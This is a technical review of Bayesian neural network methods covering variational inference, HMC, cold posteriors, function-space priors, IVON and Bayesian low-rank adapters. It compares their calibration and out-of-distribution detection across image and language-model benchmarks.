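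Farquhar, Smith and Gal judged the approximation by other standards, including accuracy on ImageNet and comparisons with HMC in weight space. A network can be accurate on ImageNet and still have poor uncertainty between clusters, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. In another reply, *Collapsed Variational Bounds for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Tomczak, Swaroop and colleagues treat the parameters of the prior as unknown too, which lets the prior adapt and gives a tighter bound. They report that mean-field inference then works well even in deep models. This addresses the pull towards a badly chosen prior, but it cannot remove the restriction on networks with one hidden layer, which applies to every mean-field Gaussian however it was trained.

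### Flexibility spent on symmetries

Reordering the hidden units in a layer does not change the function, so a layer of n units has n! equivalent settings of the weights, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴ for 50 units. Coker and colleagues note that reordering the units of a mean-field q changes neither its expected log-likelihood nor its KL divergence to the prior, so every ordering has the same ELBO.

A flexible q can cover several orderings at once, which raises the ELBO. If the posterior has k equally good, well-separated copies of a mode, covering all of them instead of one raises the ELBO by log k. The 50 orderable units have 50! orderings, so covering them all adds log 50!, or 148 nats. With tanh units, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit also preserves the function, which adds another 35 nats. This gain of 183 nats doesn't change any predictions. By comparison, the correlations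 that corrected the wide linear network took half a nat and moved its mean prediction from 0 to 1.

How much the ELBO improves is therefore a poor guide to how much predictions improve. Covering equivalent modes can even make predictions worse, because an invertible hypernetwork inevitably also generates weights between those modes, and these may fit the data badly.

Flexibility would be better used to separate changes in the weights that affect the function from those that do not. In *VIKING*, Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025) build an approximate posterior from two independent linear subspaces of the weights, designed to reflect the many ways of reparametrising the same function. This posterior allows correlations between all the weights. They report that it makes variational inference work in deep networks where mean-field approximations typically train unstably, predict poorly and are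 badly calibrated.

### Correlations from low-rank matrices

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, obtain correlations between weights more simply. They write each m × n weight matrix W as ABᵀ, where A and B are thin matrices with r columns each, and apply Bayes by Backprop to the entries of A and B. Entries of W in the same row or column can be correlated because they share random factors, but entries that share neither remain uncorrelated. This factorization reduces the number of entries to learn from mn to r(m + n).

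This q is more flexible than a mean-field Gaussian because it allows correlations between weights, but less flexible because it gives zero probability to every matrix of rank above r. Toure and Stephens call it singular because matrices of rank r or less occupy no volume in the full space of matrices.

They compared it with ordinary Bayes by Backprop and with ensembles of five networks. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar data was as follows:

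| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Mean-field | Low-rank | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult intensive-care patients | Newborns | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.738 |
| Air quality in Beijing | Air quality in Guangzhou | 0.492 | 0.710 | 0.730 |
| Film reviews | News articles | 0.622 | 0.640 | 0.657 |

The low-rank q beat the mean-field q on all three tasks, but only the difference on the Beijing air quality data was large compared with the variation between training runs. The deep ensembles detected unfamiliar data better on two tasks and had a lower log loss on both classification tasks (0.300 against 0.433 for the patients, and 0.434 against 0.527 for the reviews). But on the Beijing data, their prediction intervals contained the true value only 31% of the time, compared with 79% for both the low-rank and the mean-field q.

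Toure and Stephens found these gains in predictions and did not measure how close q was to the exact posterior. Their comparison also can't separate the effect of the correlations from the effects of the rank limit and the smaller number of parameters. Their film-review model had 1.5 million parameters, compared with 19.8 million for the mean-field version and 49.6 million for the ensemble.

### A different objective with the same q

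Calibration can improve without a more flexible q. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, 2026) replaces the ELBO with an objective based on the score, the gradient of a log density with respect to the weights. The posterior's score is computable because the evidence p(D) does not depend on the weights and so drops out of the gradient. Each iteration draws weights from the current q and uses a minibatch to estimate the posterior's score at those weights. It then adjusts q so that q's score there moves towards this estimate but stays close to its previous value.

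Kim tested the method on image classifiers with 43 million weights (ResNet-101) and 305 million (ViT-L-32), starting from pretrained weights. Both objectives used an independent Gaussian for every weight. The calibration errors (ECE) were:

| Dataset | ResNet-101, ELBO | ResNet-101, score | ViT-L-32, ELBO | ViT-L-32, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.080 | 0.044 | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| Flowers | 0.070 | 0.042 | 0.158 | 0.008 |
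| Aircraft | 0.044 | 0.018 | 0.062 | 0.052 |
| Textures | 0.352 | 0.112 | 0.190 | 0.090 |

The score-based objective had a lower ECE in every comparison, with error rates at most 1.2 percentage points lower. Its log loss improved by 1 to 16%, a smaller gain than the ECE suggests. Kim gives no ECE for the ordinary networks, so the experiment does not show that either Bayesian version was better calibrated than an ordinary network.

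Extra flexibility cannot explain these gains, since q has the same form under both objectives. A better treatment of correlations can't explain them either, because for a Gaussian posterior, matching scores with independent weights gives the same variances as maximising the ELBO, including the 0.19 in the two-weight example. The gains must come from the non-Gaussian shape of real posteriors or from how training proceeds.

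Kim measured the fit to the target distribution only on small artificial problems. On one with two modes, where q was a mixture of Gaussians, score matching reduced KL(target || q) to about a tenth of its value under ELBO training. Kim also used a normalising flow as q to forecast exchange rates, but this required shrinking the network to fewer than 5,000 weights. The squared error was 0.359 with the ELBO and 0.292 with score matching. On the same data, a network with at least 200,000 weights and an independent Gaussian for each had an error of 0.046, so shrinking the network increased the error far more than score matching reduced it.

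## Would the exact posterior give reliable uncertainty?

A Bayesian neural network can give poor uncertainty estimates because the approximate posterior q differs from the exact posterior, or because the prior or likelihood is wrong, which can make the exact posterior itself a poor guide. Better inference fixes only the first problem. The closest approximation so far to an image classifier's exact posterior gave better predictions on familiar images than methods that use less compute, but it did worse than all of them on corrupted images.

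### Sampling the posterior at great cost

Izmailov and colleagues applied HMC to a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, using 512 TPU devices. Each small step of the simulated particle needs the gradient over the whole training set, and each sample took 70,248 steps, or roughly an hour. They ran three separate chains of 290 samples and discarded the first 50 of each, which still depended on the starting point. In total, the chains took computation equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 25,000 passes for the ensemble of 50 networks they used for comparison.

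Even this does not guarantee samples from the exact posterior. One check compares the variance within a single chain with the variance of all the chains pooled together. The standard measure, which is 1 when the two match, was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted class probabilities on test images, but it was far larger for some individual weights. The chains had therefore reached different regions of weight space but made similar predictions, which are what determine the uncertainty.

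The table compares HMC with methods that need less compute. Agreement is the share of images for which a method and HMC predict the same class. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between their class probabilities, averaged over images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two. SGLD and cyclical SGHMC sample by adding noise to ordinary minibatch training steps, so they need much less compute than HMC but are biased.

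| Method | Accuracy, familiar | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
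| Ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |

On familiar images, HMC was more accurate than the ensemble and had a better log-likelihood. The ensemble was closer to HMC than mean-field inference was, although mean-field inference explicitly approximates the posterior and the ensemble does not. Izmailov and colleagues started mean-field training from a single trained network, and a Gaussian q can cover only one mode of the posterior, whereas the members of an ensemble can reach different modes.

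Approximating the posterior more closely did not improve calibration. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble and mean-field inference were the best calibrated, while HMC's confidence was somewhat below its accuracy.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

The same study used the confidence of the averaged prediction to separate CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones. It compared HMC and the ensemble with two specialised detectors, ODIN and a method based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal activations lie from those of the training classes. The AUROC was:

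| Unfamiliar images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| House numbers | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

HMC's advantage over the ensemble on CIFAR-100 was negligible, given how much more computation it took. On house numbers, HMC's nearly exact posterior ranked a random pair of images in the wrong order about 12% of the time, compared with 1% for the Mahalanobis method, a score designed for detection and computed from one network.

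Approximate Bayesian methods can still help a lot when data are scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained networks on 5,000 MNIST digits and tested detection on four unfamiliar datasets. With entropy as the score, the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.84 for an ordinary network and between 0.93 and 0.999 for a Bayesian one. But the ordinary network had no prior or equivalent penalty on its weights, so part of the gain may come from regularisation. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and networks pretrained on ImageNet, the Bayesian version improved the AUROC by only 0.003 to 0.011.

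### Corrupted images

Many practical failures involve familiar objects under changed conditions, such as a camera that produces noisier images. This is a form of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and correct labels does not. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared methods on shifted data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the shift increased, even for methods that were well calibrated on familiar data. Deep ensembles performed best overall.

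Izmailov and colleagues used the same 16 corruptions, which include several kinds of noise and blur, at five strengths. HMC had the lowest average accuracy, six points below the ensemble and level with a single ordinary network. At high strengths, it did worse than the single network. Its log-likelihood was also poor, so its greater uncertainty did not make up for the extra errors. Cyclical SGHMC agreed with HMC more often than SGLD did, and was less accurate than SGLD on corrupted images. Izmailov and colleagues therefore suggest that the good results of approximate Bayesian methods under corruption may be a sign that these methods approximate the posterior poorly.

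The architecture also affects how uncertainty responds to corrupted images. In *Looking at the posterior*, Linander, Balabanov and colleagues (2022) added black or white pixels to digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 images, using ensembles to approximate the posterior. On the CIFAR-10 images, the entropy of the averaged prediction closely tracked the accuracy of a fully connected network. For a small attention-based network, accuracy fell as mutual information rose, but entropy did not predict accuracy among images with the same mutual information. A rule for rejecting uncertain images that works for one architecture may therefore not work for another.

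### Weights that the training data never constrain

A follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), traces HMC's failure to directions in weight space that the training data don't constrain. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST images are black, with value zero, in every training example. Like w₂ in the toy classifier, the weights on these "dead pixels" have no effect on the likelihood, so under an independent prior their posterior is the same as their prior. Ordinary training with weight decay instead pushes them to zero.

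Suppose a hidden ReLU unit has 100 dead pixels among its inputs, each weight on them has prior N(0, 1), and noise raises all 100 pixels to 0.5. Together, these pixels add a random number with variance 100 × 0.5² = 25 to the unit's input. If the other pixels contribute −1, a network with zero weights on the dead pixels correctly leaves the unit off. Across the sampled networks, the unit's input is distributed as N(−1, 25), and its average output after the ReLU is 1.5. Drawing more samples does not remove this error, because the average itself is wrong. The error affects every unit in the first layer, so later layers receive inputs unlike any they had in training.

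A linear model would be safer than one with ReLU units. In the toy classifier, suppose w₁ = 3 and an input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4.6. With w₂ = 0, the classifier gives class A a probability of 0.95. Averaging over a N(0, 1) posterior for w₂ lowers this to about 0.73, but the predicted class stays the same because the random contributions are symmetric around zero. ReLU units break this symmetry, so averaging can change the predicted class.

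The same prior spread was an advantage in the toy classifier, because the training data gave no information about the effect of x₂. Noise in the corner of a digit is different because anyone who knows about images would ignore it, but neither the training data nor an independent Gaussian prior contains that knowledge. An ensemble trained with weight decay is robust to the noise because all its members set the free weights near zero, but this also means they would not disagree about an unfamiliar input for which those weights matter.

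Dead pixels are a special case of a linear dependence between inputs. If some weighted sum of the inputs is the same for every training example, the corresponding combination of first-layer weights and bias keeps its prior distribution in the exact posterior. In the earlier linear model with x₂ = −x₁, that combination was w₁ + w₂. Mean-field inference understated its variance, which made q overconfident about unfamiliar inputs but would also make q less sensitive to irrelevant noise in the same direction. Mean-field inference does not reduce sensitivity to noise in dead pixels, because the best q for their weights is the prior.

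For convolutional networks, the relevant dependence is between the pixels of the small patches that the first layer processes. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues confirmed on MNIST that HMC samples followed the prior in directions where the inputs or patches barely varied, while ordinary training set the weights there close to zero. When they added noise to test images along the 50 directions with the least variation, it hurt HMC but not the ordinary network. Noise along the 50 directions with the most variation affected both about equally.

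The resulting drop in accuracy can be large. On the most strongly pixelated CIFAR-10 images, HMC with the 20-layer network was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for ordinary training, although HMC was over five percentage points more accurate on clean images. On images of digits with artificial fog added, a small convolutional network with a heavy-tailed prior did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

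### A prior that follows the data

The proposed remedy is a prior called EmpCov, which gives the first-layer weights little variance in directions where the inputs do not vary:

p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. The weight on a dead pixel gets variance ε. If ε is 0.0001, the 100 dead pixels in the example above add 0.0025 to the variance instead of 25, and the unit stays off. For a convolutional layer, Σ is the covariance of the patches. EmpCov uses the training inputs but not their labels.

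In the experiments, EmpCov made HMC more accurate on most corruptions and competitive with deep ensembles. HMC still did worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and EmpCov alone barely improved a convolutional network on MNIST, which needed a second prior that also restricts the sum of the weights. These gains are in accuracy, and the same prior could make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. If it makes the sampled networks insensitive to a direction, it also keeps their predictions from differing when an unfamiliar input differs only in that direction.

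### The dispute over cold posteriors

A year before the HMC study, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) argued in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that the posterior predicts badly even on data similar to the training set. They sampled the weights of a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and of a text classifier trained on film reviews. At temperature 1, which gives the ordinary posterior, both predicted worse than networks trained in the usual way. On CIFAR-10, temperatures below 0.1 gave better accuracy, log loss, Brier score and calibration, and even a temperature of 0.0001 beat both the ordinary posterior and a single network trained in the usual way. This improvement at temperatures below 1 is called the cold posterior effect.

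Apart from rescaling the prior, a temperature of 0.1 amounts to counting every training example ten times. If Bayes' rule with the right model is optimal, this should make predictions worse. Wenzel and colleagues therefore looked for a fault in the sampler, the likelihood or the prior. To test the sampler, they generated data from small networks drawn from the prior, so that temperature 1 had to be best on average. Both their sampler and HMC performed best at that temperature. They questioned how useful more accurate approximations would be if the posterior itself is poor.

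Data augmentation turned out to be an important part of the explanation. Augmentation trains the network on randomly flipped and shifted versions of each image. Izmailov and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with the original code, with and without it:

| Normalisation layers | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log loss, T = 1 | Log loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
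| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Without data augmentation, cooling the posterior made the predictions worse. In the HMC experiment on film reviews, temperature 1 also gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of the six temperatures tested. But these results don't make the exact posterior the best practical choice for images. An ordinary network that Wenzel and colleagues trained with augmentation reached 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than HMC without augmentation, although the two networks differed in other details.

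Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, explain the connection in terms of how much each label counts. Suppose that every combination of class probabilities is equally likely before training, which is like starting with one imaginary label for each class. With 100 classes, one real label then gives the correct class an expected probability of 2/101, or about 2%. If the likelihood has a temperature of 0.01, the real label counts 100 times and the probability becomes 101/200, or 50.5%. A real network's prior is not uniform, but the example shows that the standard likelihood can imply far more label noise than a carefully labelled dataset contains.

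Augmentation makes this worse. If each image has K possible versions and each training step picks one at random, every version contributes its likelihood to the power 1/K. If the network's outputs for ten versions are as unrelated as those for different images, each version counts as a tenth of a label. With ten classes, the expected probability of the correct class falls from 18% to 11%. A temperature of 1/K makes each version count as a full label, which is too much if the versions are nearly identical, since ten copies of an image contain no more information than one.

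Augmentation is only part of the explanation. Laurence Aitchison pointed out that benchmark datasets often keep only images on which several people agreed. If H labellers all had to choose the same class, the likelihood of that label is p(y | x, w)^H, which has the same form as a likelihood with temperature 1/H. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that this curation accounts for only part of the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with curation alone, with augmentation alone and with the prior alone.

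These cases seem to have underfitting in common. Zhang (2024) proves in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the resulting posterior underfits. Zhang also shows that posteriors with other temperatures are ordinary Bayesian posteriors for different combinations of prior and likelihood. In regression, for example, Zhang and Randrianarisoa note that raising a Gaussian likelihood to the power 1/T gives the exact posterior of a model whose noise variance is T times as large. Tuning the temperature is then the same as tuning the assumed noise, but the standard likelihood for classification has no noise setting to tune.

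Recent results extend the effect beyond image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested Bayesian Q-learning, in which an agent learns the value of its actions, at five temperatures on a set of simplified Atari games. Average performance over 50 runs was better at lower temperatures. One might have expected cooling to hurt performance, because the agent needs uncertainty to explore and cooling reduces it.

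A low temperature can also compensate for a poor q, as Odgers and colleagues found for mean-field inference on familiar inputs. Wenzel and colleagues list variational papers that use KL weights from 0.5 down to 0.00001, but those low weights could be compensating for a poor q, so they are not enough evidence that the exact posterior is at fault.

Errors in the likelihood's assumptions about noise carry over to the exact posterior. Cooling the posterior can correct for them on data similar to the training set, but it also narrows the distribution over weights. In the covariate-shift experiments of Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, a temperature of 0.01 improved performance under some kinds of noise, worsened it under other corruptions, and on average helped little or not at all.

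### Why a prior over weights says little about functions

People who choose a prior usually have beliefs about predictions, such as how smooth a function is or how noisy the labels are. A Gaussian prior over weights expresses these beliefs only indirectly, through the architecture. For example, if every weight in a ReLU network has the prior N(0, 1), a layer with 100 inputs multiplies the typical size of its signals by about √50, or 7, and a layer with 10 inputs by about √5, or 2.2. Three such layers multiply it by about 350 in the wider network and 11 in the narrower one. When class scores are in the hundreds, softmax puts almost all the probability on one class, so the same prior can imply much more confident predictions in the wider network.

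Wenzel and colleagues drew 20-layer networks from a N(0, 1) prior and ran the CIFAR-10 training images through each one. Each network favoured the same few classes for nearly every image, which few people would consider a reasonable belief about photographs. The favoured classes differed between networks, so the average over many draws was close to uniform and hid the problem. Changing the prior variance did not remove the cold posterior effect in their experiments.

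On familiar data, the choice of weight prior can matter little. Izmailov and colleagues compared a Gaussian, a mixture of Gaussians and a heavy-tailed logistic prior on film reviews, and accuracy varied only from 86.3% to 86.9%. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, varied the width of a Gaussian prior for a CIFAR-10 network trained with augmentation. Before training, networks drawn from the wider priors were much more confident, but after training at temperature 1, confidence was low whatever the width. In the dead-pixel example, by contrast, the prior alone determines the weights attached to the dead pixels, so a prior that seems harmless on familiar test data can still determine the predictions on shifted data.

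A prior can instead apply directly to predictions. Marek and colleagues multiplied the usual weight prior by a term, called DirClip, that favours very small probabilities for some classes on the training inputs, without using their labels. At temperature 1, strengthening this term raised training accuracy from 88% to 99% and test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, nearly as high as with a cold posterior. This supports the view that the ordinary posterior assumes too much label noise.

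Such priors have their own problems. DirClip does not depend on which class is correct, so a strong version can push a wrong initial prediction towards certainty. Beyond a certain strength, sampling from random starting weights gave only chance accuracy (10%), and Marek and colleagues had to start from a network that already fitted all the training data. DirClip also gives higher density to small class probabilities, which do not always mean a confident prediction. With three classes, one setting made the density about 300 times higher for a prediction with two near-even probabilities and a tiny third than for a 99% confident one.

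### Function-space variational inference

Function-space variational inference replaces the KL divergence between distributions over weights with one between distributions over functions. Shengyang Sun and colleagues proposed an early version in 2019. The objective is

E_q[log p(D | f)] − KL(q(f) || p(f))

where f is the function that the network computes. The network still has random weights, but q(f) is the distribution over functions that they produce. The prior p(f) can be a Gaussian process that is smooth and stays uncertain away from the data, so the researcher can state beliefs about predictions directly.

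This also removes the reward for covering equivalent weights, such as the two solutions in the earlier example y = abx. Covering both raises the ordinary ELBO but leaves the function-space objective the same, because q(f) does not change.

The main difficulty is computing the KL divergence, since a function has a value at every possible input. In practice, training compares q and the prior at a finite set of measurement points, and how the network behaves elsewhere depends on its architecture. The choice of points matters for safety because, if none of them resembles a corrupted image, the prior's predictions for such images may have no effect on training. Covering the relevant images is hard because random points in pixel space mostly look like noise.

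The density of the network's outputs is usually unknown, even at a few inputs, because many settings of the weights can produce the same outputs. Training must either estimate this density from samples or replace the network with a linear approximation around its mean weights, which makes the outputs Gaussian. Computing the KL divergence between two Gaussians over M function values then takes on the order of M³ operations.

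The divergence can also be infinite. For example, the model y = wx always gives f(2) = 2f(1). A Gaussian process prior that lets these two values vary separately gives zero probability to the line where q puts all its probability. Neural networks are more flexible, but have the same problem once the number of measurement points exceeds the number of weights. With fewer points the divergence may be finite, but then the objective depends on how many points are used and where they lie.

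A prior over functions does not ensure reliable uncertainty either. Function-space inference had low detection scores under the stronger attacks of Feng and colleagues.

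## Can these methods be used on large networks and language models?

Variational training can match standard training on networks with up to 773 million weights. On larger language models, researchers have applied it only to small added parts, and the largest such model with published results appears to have 32 billion weights. Most of these results concern multiple-choice questions, where simpler methods often calibrate the model about as well.

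Size makes variational inference harder in several ways. A mean-field q doubles the number of parameters, to 1.55 billion for a network with 773 million weights. Sampling the weights adds noise to gradients that are already noisy from small minibatches. Every prediction also takes several passes through the network, often ten or more.

### Learning the variance from the gradient

Shen and colleagues' optimiser, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), deals with the first two problems. Its q is still a mean-field Gaussian, but IVON calculates the standard deviations from the curvature of the loss instead of running gradient descent on them. Curvature is how fast the gradient changes as a weight changes. Where it is high, a small change in the weight damages the fit, so q should be narrow.

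For each weight, IVON stores a mean m, a running average g of the gradient and a running estimate h of the curvature. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw the weights, w = m + σε, with ε from a standard normal distribution.
2. Compute the gradient ĝ of the average minibatch loss at w by ordinary backpropagation.
3. Estimate the curvature from the same gradient, ĥ = ĝ(w − m)/σ².
4. Move g slightly towards ĝ and h slightly towards ĥ, and add a small positive correction to h.
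5. Update the mean, m ← m − α(g + δm)/(h + δ), where α is the step size and δ is a weight-decay setting that acts as the prior.
6. Set the standard deviation, σ = 1/√(N(h + δ)), where N is the number of training examples.

To see why step 3 works, suppose the loss is ½a(w − c)², which has curvature a. The gradient at w is a(w − c), so ĥ equals aε² + a(m − c)ε/σ, and its average over ε is a. A single estimate is very noisy, so h must change slowly. With a typical setting, h averages over roughly the last 20,000 steps. Some estimates are negative and could make h + δ negative, which would make σ meaningless. The correction in step 4 keeps h + δ positive by stopping it from falling by more than half in one step.

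In the one-weight model, the loss ½(2 − w)² has curvature 1, and both N and δ are 1. Step 6 then gives a variance of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the mean converges to 1, so q is the exact posterior. IVON reduces the computation needed to find the best mean-field Gaussian, but that Gaussian still understates the variances of correlated weights.

The standard optimiser for language models, AdamW, already stores two running averages for each weight, so IVON needs about the same storage. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) compared the two optimisers on models that answer questions about images. Training with IVON took 0.8% longer on one model and 4.2% longer on a larger one, which also needed moderately more memory.

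### IVON on GPT-2 and ImageNet

Shen and colleagues trained language models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on about 49 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token; lower is better. Perplexity was 12.6 for IVON and 13.0 for AdamW with 773 million weights (a difference of 0.03 nats per token), 14.1 and 14.5 with 355 million, and 17.9 and 18.1 with 125 million. They tuned IVON's settings on a smaller model but took AdamW's from earlier work, so tuning may explain part of the difference. Averaging over sampled networks reduced perplexity further, but only with more than eight samples.

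These figures show that variational training no longer has to make a language model worse, but not whether the model becomes less certain on unfamiliar text.

The results on ImageNet allow a closer look at where the improvement comes from. The network was a ResNet-50, which has about 26 million weights, and SGD is stochastic gradient descent:

| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
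| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| IVON, average of 64 samples | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

IVON was barely better calibrated than SGD when it used only the mean weights. Averaging 64 samples, which requires 64 passes for each prediction, accounts for about four fifths of its improvement in ECE over SGD. The mean weights alone give most of the improvement in accuracy and log loss. Training with noise therefore seems to find a better single network, perhaps because it favours regions where the loss is flat, as Shen and colleagues suggest.

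On CIFAR-10, IVON had an ECE of 0.008 and a log loss of 0.219, compared with 0.053 and 0.289 for Bayes by Backprop. Both use an independent Gaussian for every weight, so the way Bayes by Backprop trains q must account for much of its weakness on this task. MC dropout matched IVON's ECE but had a log loss of 0.242. A deep ensemble of five networks had a lower log loss than either, at 0.198, but a higher ECE, at 0.014. In detecting house numbers, IVON had an AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.880 for MC dropout and 0.867 for SGD.

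Shen and colleagues report that IVON does not work well with batch normalisation, a common component of image classifiers. They also think the computational overhead of drawing samples will be difficult to remove. Later pretraining work has not been at a larger scale. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) used GPT-2 with 125 million weights, and its modification of IVON improved perplexity only about as much as tripling the batch size, which requires the same amount of computation.

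IVON's noise has uses besides measuring uncertainty. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses it in reinforcement learning to make a language model try more varied answers. The paper replaces N in step 6 with an adjustable number that controls the amount of noise. The width of q then reflects how much exploration is useful, so it no longer estimates the width of the posterior.

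### Distributions over adapters

A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix W₀ to W₀ + BA, where W₀ stays fixed, B has r columns and A has r rows. With r = 8, adapting the language model Qwen2.5-7B means training 3.8 million numbers instead of 7 billion. Several methods treat only the adapter as uncertain.

*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) applies Bayes by Backprop to the adapter matrix A and trains a single value for each entry of B. B starts at zero so that the adapter does not change the original model at first. If B were random too, the noise would disturb the model's outputs from the start of training. As in Toure and Stephens's low-rank networks, shared random factors correlate the weights in each column of the full matrix. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) instead trains a Gaussian over the whole adapter with IVON, which requires changing only a few lines of code.

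BLoB adds 1.6 million parameters to the adapter for Qwen2.5-7B. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, reduce this to 912 with ScalaBL. They write the new matrix as W₀ + B diag(s) A and make only the r scales in s random. All the variation between sampled models then comes from 456 random numbers. As with Krueger and colleagues' hypernetwork, which generated only the scale of each unit, the drawback is that the samples do not capture uncertainty about directions.

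*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces DALorRA, a method that switches whole components of the adapter on and off. These components are the r matrices that sum to BA, each the product of a column of B and the matching row of A. DALorRA learns the probability of including each one, using a smooth approximation to the on/off choice during training. The method resembles MC dropout with learned rates and adds 520 parameters to the adapter for Llama-3.1-8B.

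The table gives the calibration error (ECE) on two datasets. Winogrande-Small has two-choice commonsense questions and 640 training examples. OpenBookQA has four-choice science questions and 4,960 training examples. The Qwen results come from Samplawski and colleagues and the Llama results from Zhang and colleagues:

| Method | Qwen 7B, Winogrande | Qwen 7B, OpenBookQA | Llama 8B, Winogrande | Llama 8B, OpenBookQA | Qwen 32B, Winogrande | Qwen 32B, OpenBookQA |
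|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.201 | 0.064 | 0.170 | 0.098 | 0.129 | 0.022 |
| MC dropout | 0.202 | 0.066 | 0.161 | 0.098 | 0.122 | 0.025 |
| Ensemble of adapters | 0.191 | 0.050 | 0.147 | 0.082 | 0.112 | 0.019 |
| BLoB | 0.079 | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.034 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| ScalaBL | 0.089 | 0.024 | – | – | 0.109 | 0.023 |
| DALorRA | – | – | 0.078 | 0.031 | – | – |

The predicted probabilities of the 7B and 8B models improved greatly, while accuracy hardly changed. On Winogrande-Small, the ordinary Qwen 7B adapter was right 79% of the time but had a log loss of 1.94. Its confident mistakes made this worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving both answers a probability of 0.5. BLoB and ScalaBL both scored 0.51.

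Most of this advantage disappears on Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights. An ensemble of three ordinary adapters had the lowest ECE on four of six datasets and the lowest log loss on four. The ordinary adapter was already well calibrated on OpenBookQA, which left little to improve. Qwen2.5-32B appears to be the largest model tested with variational inference over weights, so it is unclear whether the method would help on models many times larger.

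Calibration was worse on unfamiliar subjects. When Zhang and colleagues trained on OpenBookQA and tested on college chemistry questions, the ECE was 0.325 for the ordinary adapter, 0.189 for the ensemble, 0.148 for BLoB and 0.146 for DALorRA. The variational methods were much less overconfident than the ordinary adapter, but their ECE was still more than four times as large as on the familiar questions.

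These adapters add little or no training time. BLoB took 6% longer to train than an ordinary adapter, and DALorRA took 60 to 72% as long. But with ten samples for each prediction, testing took about ten times as long for BLoB and six to eight times as long for DALorRA. Zhang and colleagues tried a single pass in which each component of the adapter is set to its average strength, and report that calibration remained competitive. If so, part of the gain in calibration comes from a better-regularised adapter and not from disagreement between samples.

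*Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (Xiang, Li and Lu, 2026) makes only the last layer random, so the rest of the model runs once for each prediction. Like the learned part of an epinet, this layer cannot distinguish two inputs if the earlier layers give them the same features.

### Temperature scaling and other baselines

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's class scores by one number, fitted on held-out labelled examples, before the softmax. This number is unrelated to the temperature that weights the entropy of q. The method takes one pass and does not change which answer the model scores highest. With two possible answers, it also leaves the AUROC based on confidence unchanged.

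*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared it with variational adapters on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. On OpenBookQA, it was competitive with BLoB at every size and on every measure of uncertainty. It was also competitive with training-free Bayesianization (TFB), which adds as much noise to a finished adapter as possible without reducing accuracy by more than a chosen tolerance. The width of the resulting q depends on that tolerance, so it is not an estimate of the posterior's width.

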